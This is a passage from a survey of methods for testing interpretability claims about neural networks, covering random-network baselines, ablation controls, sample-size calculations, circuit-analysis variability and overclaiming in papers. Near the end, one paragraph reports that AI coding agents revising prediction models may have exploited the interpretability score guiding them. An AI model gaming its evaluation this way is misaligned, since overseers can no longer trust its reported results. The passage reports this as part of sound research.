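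Displaced complexity causes a mismatch whenever the measure covers only the readable part of the model, as the SoLU ratings did. If a developer reports how much of each prediction comes from a side channel, the complexity is still displaced, but the measure accounts for it. The patterns are therefore distinct, although they often occur together, when unreadable computation moves to a part of the model that the measure doesn't cover and no comparison reveals the omission.

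### Replacing everything outside the readable part

To check for displaced complexity, a researcher keeps the readable part, replaces everything else with values that carry no information about the input, and measures the remaining performance. Suppose a model is 80 per cent accurate, guessing gives 10 per cent, and the readable part alone gives 45 per cent. The readable part then accounts for 35 of the 70 points above guessing, or half.

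The reverse replacement is also necessary. If the model still reaches 78 per cent when the researcher scrambles only the readable part, the model hardly needs that part, however well it does by itself. Debot and Marra's score for side channels uses the first replacement, and scrambling the concept predictions is the reverse. Nobody has published either test for a SoLU model.

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement values. Zeros may push the network into a state it never normally reaches, while averages may leave useful information in place. Using values from other inputs is usually the hardest test to pass. A result that holds for only one type of replacement is weak evidence.

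### Running the measure on a network with nothing to read

Proxy mismatch shows up when a network that nobody could interpret in the intended sense scores high on the measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

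The paper turns the idea into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same interpretability method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two match it, p is 3/21, or 0.14. Testing many layers calls for smaller p-values, which require more copies. A simple correction for 12 layers divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 12, to about 0.0042, and reaching that takes at least 239 copies.

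The first demonstration used BERT, an older language model from Google, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

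Despite these results, BERT's other layers may still contain information about sentiment and grammar. Much of that information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so a comparison with guessing cannot show what training added.

### Adding a trivial competitor

The check for a missing baseline also uses weak alternatives, but it tests whether a design is worth having, not whether a score can be trusted. The baseline should therefore be something a sensible developer might use instead. Studies have used equal attention weights, a plain heat map and logistic regression.

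Another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the input itself as a baseline. Earlier researchers had probed language models for the latitude and longitude of places named in a text. The vectors for the place names, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. This is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the random copies vary so little that even a small difference can be many standard deviations wide. Researchers therefore have to report the size of the gain as well as its significance.

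The compute required is seldom a good reason to skip these comparisons, because randomly rotating a layer's activations, shuffling labels or re-randomising a single block doesn't involve retraining the network, even a large one. Each tests something different, so a paper should explain why it uses a particular one.

### Activation range, raters and sample size

Measures that rely on the strongest activations need samples from the whole range, with equal numbers from each interval of strength. The test inputs should also separate rival explanations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where a translation model is trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male". Only a text that breaks this pattern, such as a sentence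 about a man who isn't a doctor, can show which. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a claim about this neuron is falsifiable only with such a text.

Raters should not know which design a neuron comes from or which side of a layer norm an activation comes from. Mixing random directions into the same sample would show how often raters find meaning where none exists.

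The number of neurons needed depends on the size of the gain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each model needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

neurons. For a rise from 35 to 60 per cent this gives 59, almost exactly the 60 that the SoLU team rated per model. For the rise from 33 to 42 per cent that they saw in their largest model, it gives about 450.

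Showing that two designs are equally readable takes a large sample. If raters can label 60 per cent of neurons in both, sampling 100 neurons per model leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way on the difference. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 740 per model. This particularly affects stricter tests because they often lead to the conclusion that a gain is no better than a baseline, which is easy to reach with a small sample.

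### The stricter tests under the same scrutiny

Several tests in the table searched for a worst case, such as attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals, noise that moved a prototype's match, or car parts that could stand in for birds. A successful search refutes the claim that an explanation never misleads while the prediction stays the same, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The compression experiment with prototype networks is better evidence of how often it happens because it involved no such search.

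Random networks are also open to dispute as a baseline. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation faithfully. The results also depend on how the weights are randomised. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's real starting weights did, so a researcher could widen or narrow the gap by choosing between them.

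The comparison between trained and random networks also depends on the data. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts appear rarely, and this rarity already corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If so, similar results for trained and random networks on text are partly due to the text.

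Tests with known answers avoid the problem of choosing a random network, but Chaszczewicz notes that their results may not carry over to real data. For example, the artificial activations used to test autoencoders represent each feature as a single direction, which a real model may not do.

A strict test therefore needs a positive control, an example that ought to pass and does. In the attention experiments, the control was the models whose encoders kept words separate, where attention agreed much better with gradients. Korznikov and colleagues' control was the TopK autoencoder, which recovered nearly all of the known features when they were equally common. Without a positive control, a method's failure may be due to a flaw in the test. One of the autoencoder benchmarks was flawed because it ranked an ideal autoencoder below several trained ones.

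### Explanations as estimates

Comparison with random networks is only the first step that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. Its broader position is that an explanation is an estimate, like a poll result, and needs a stated target, a margin of error and a test against alternatives. An explanation e is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if this neuron were zero?" Its risk is its average error over the questions that matter:

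L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

Here q is a question drawn from a chosen collection, E is the average over that collection, and D is the size of the error. A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of its parts.

A small example shows how a task can fail to be identifiable. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to zero and checks the output. A circuit with only A passes perfectly, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smaller circuit does not help, because the two are the same size.

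The remedy is to compare the circuit with the network in more tests. Setting B to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input is, but the circuit with only A still predicts the input and is wrong when X is 0. When A is set to 0, the network still outputs X because B supplies it, while the same circuit predicts 0 and is wrong when X is 1. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the evaluation gives equal weight to five tests: the normal output and the output with each unit set to 0 or to 1. Either single-unit circuit then has a risk of 0.2, and the circuit with both units has a risk of 0. Using fewer tests can only leave more explanations tied. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

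The paper distinguishes estimates that vary with the sample, explanations too simple to fit, incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and measurements of something other than what the claim is about. The last is close to proxy mismatch. Incompatible explanations that fit equally well are not among the three patterns, though several cases show them. Models can make the same predictions with different attention weights, latents change when researchers retrain an autoencoder, and a prototype network can lose many prototypes without losing accuracy. A strong baseline and a sound measure would not remove this problem. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not an arbitrary one.

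The framework prevents researchers from hiding which collection of questions they chose, but not from choosing one that favours their explanation. It also explicitly excludes studies of whether people can use an explanation, because it is meant to assess fidelity to the network. An interpretability gain concerns what people understand, so passing all these statistical tests would show that an explanation is faithful, but not that it improves interpretability.

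### Conclusions that change with the analyst

Many interpretability results depend on settings that reasonable researchers choose differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this dependence for circuits in the smallest GPT-2 model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He varied seven choices, including how to replace the deleted parts of the model and how to score a circuit, using only options from published implementations. He fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

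A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The flip rate is the probability that two combinations give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where n is the number of combinations that give a particular statement, the sum runs over all statements, and N is the total. If six of ten analyses say "early layers" and four say "late layers", F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53.

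Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2 per cent. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1 per cent of the analyses), and the next most common to late layers (28.5 per cent). Holding the scoring method constant, the most influential single choice, lowered the rate only to 59.4 per cent. Much of the disagreement concerned circuit size. When he removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the location.

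His comparison with random circuits shows why a baseline should account for circuit size. Over all sizes, the random circuits seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7 per cent. But a large random circuit touches every component and therefore always yields the same statement. At equal size the order reversed, with flip rates of 27.5 per cent for discovered circuits and 42.3 per cent for random ones. The discovered circuits do carry information, which a baseline that ignored size would have hidden.

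The headline figure probably overstates the disagreement between competent analysts. A third of the circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size, and these smallest circuits scored 0.51, which is about chance, so few analysts would offer them as explanations. Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit's size also found no acceptable circuit for 52.3 per cent of the combinations, and the circuits it did accept came disproportionately from one scoring method. The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not been run when it was published.

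### Wording that outruns the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace many failures to users concluding more than a method establishes. They use Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs. The lowest is evidence that two things go together, the middle is evidence that changing one thing changes another on average, and the top is evidence of what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

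The cases in the table fit this ladder well. Heat maps and autoencoder labels give evidence of association, while deleting words or correcting concepts gives evidence about interventions. The claim "The model called this review negative because it attended to *waste*" is about a single case and belongs on the top rung. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to autoencoders, noting that good reconstruction with few active latents shows that an autoencoder met its training objective, but many different sets of directions can meet it about equally well.

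To estimate how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5 per cent were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the method supported (95 per cent interval 44 to 63 per cent). In 12.4 per cent the gap was two rungs. Language models did the scoring, and their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, below the standard of 0.6 set beforehand. The result also depends on the rule that words such as "encodes" and "represents" assert a top-rung claim, when many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure does not show the findings to be unreliable.

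Other proposals would change what papers have to report. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects to papers that support a causal claim with a good faithfulness or monosemanticity score without stating the assumptions the claim depends on. It would require papers to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name those assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for circuits that covers most of the checks above, including random baselines, new data and stability across random starts. When an automated version was run on a toy circuit explanation, the explanation met most of the criteria but had not been tested with several starting points or different ways of breaking ties during pruning.

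Disclosure rules take little effort and would have helped with several of these cases, but a stated assumption helps only if someone tests it. The SoLU paper disclosed its layer norm problem in its opening summary and still reported a net gain that its researchers later stopped claiming.

### These cases were chosen because they failed

The five main cases are included because a later test removed or reduced the original gain, so they cannot show how often that happens. If 100 published designs faced a strict test, five cases picked from 20 failures would look the same as five picked from 90.

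The selection also distorts how often each pattern appears. Missing baselines may be over-represented because researchers can easily check for them by adding an equal-weights model or a randomised network, while displaced complexity is harder to detect. A surprising failure makes a better paper than a confirmation, so designs that pass a second test probably get less attention.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also notes a bias in the other direction. Researchers usually compare models while introducing a new one, which can unintentionally tilt the results towards it. The first reports of a gain are therefore likely to overstate it even when it is real, and some shrinkage under a second test is normal.

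*Agentic-imodels* (2026) gives a partial view of a group of models that nobody selected for failure. AI coding agents wrote and revised many prediction models, using an interpretability score to guide the revisions. Some models scored far lower on new interpretability tests than they had during development, a sign that the agents may have exploited the original tests. The gain carried over for most models, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.65 across 228 results. However, that correlation excludes the models that failed, so it does not describe the whole group. Both scores also come from automated tests, not from people.

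To estimate how often interpretability gains fail, researchers would need to choose a set of designs before anyone knew how those designs would fare, such as every interpretable architecture accepted at one conference in one year. They would then need to run the same checks on all of them and publish both the passes and the failures.
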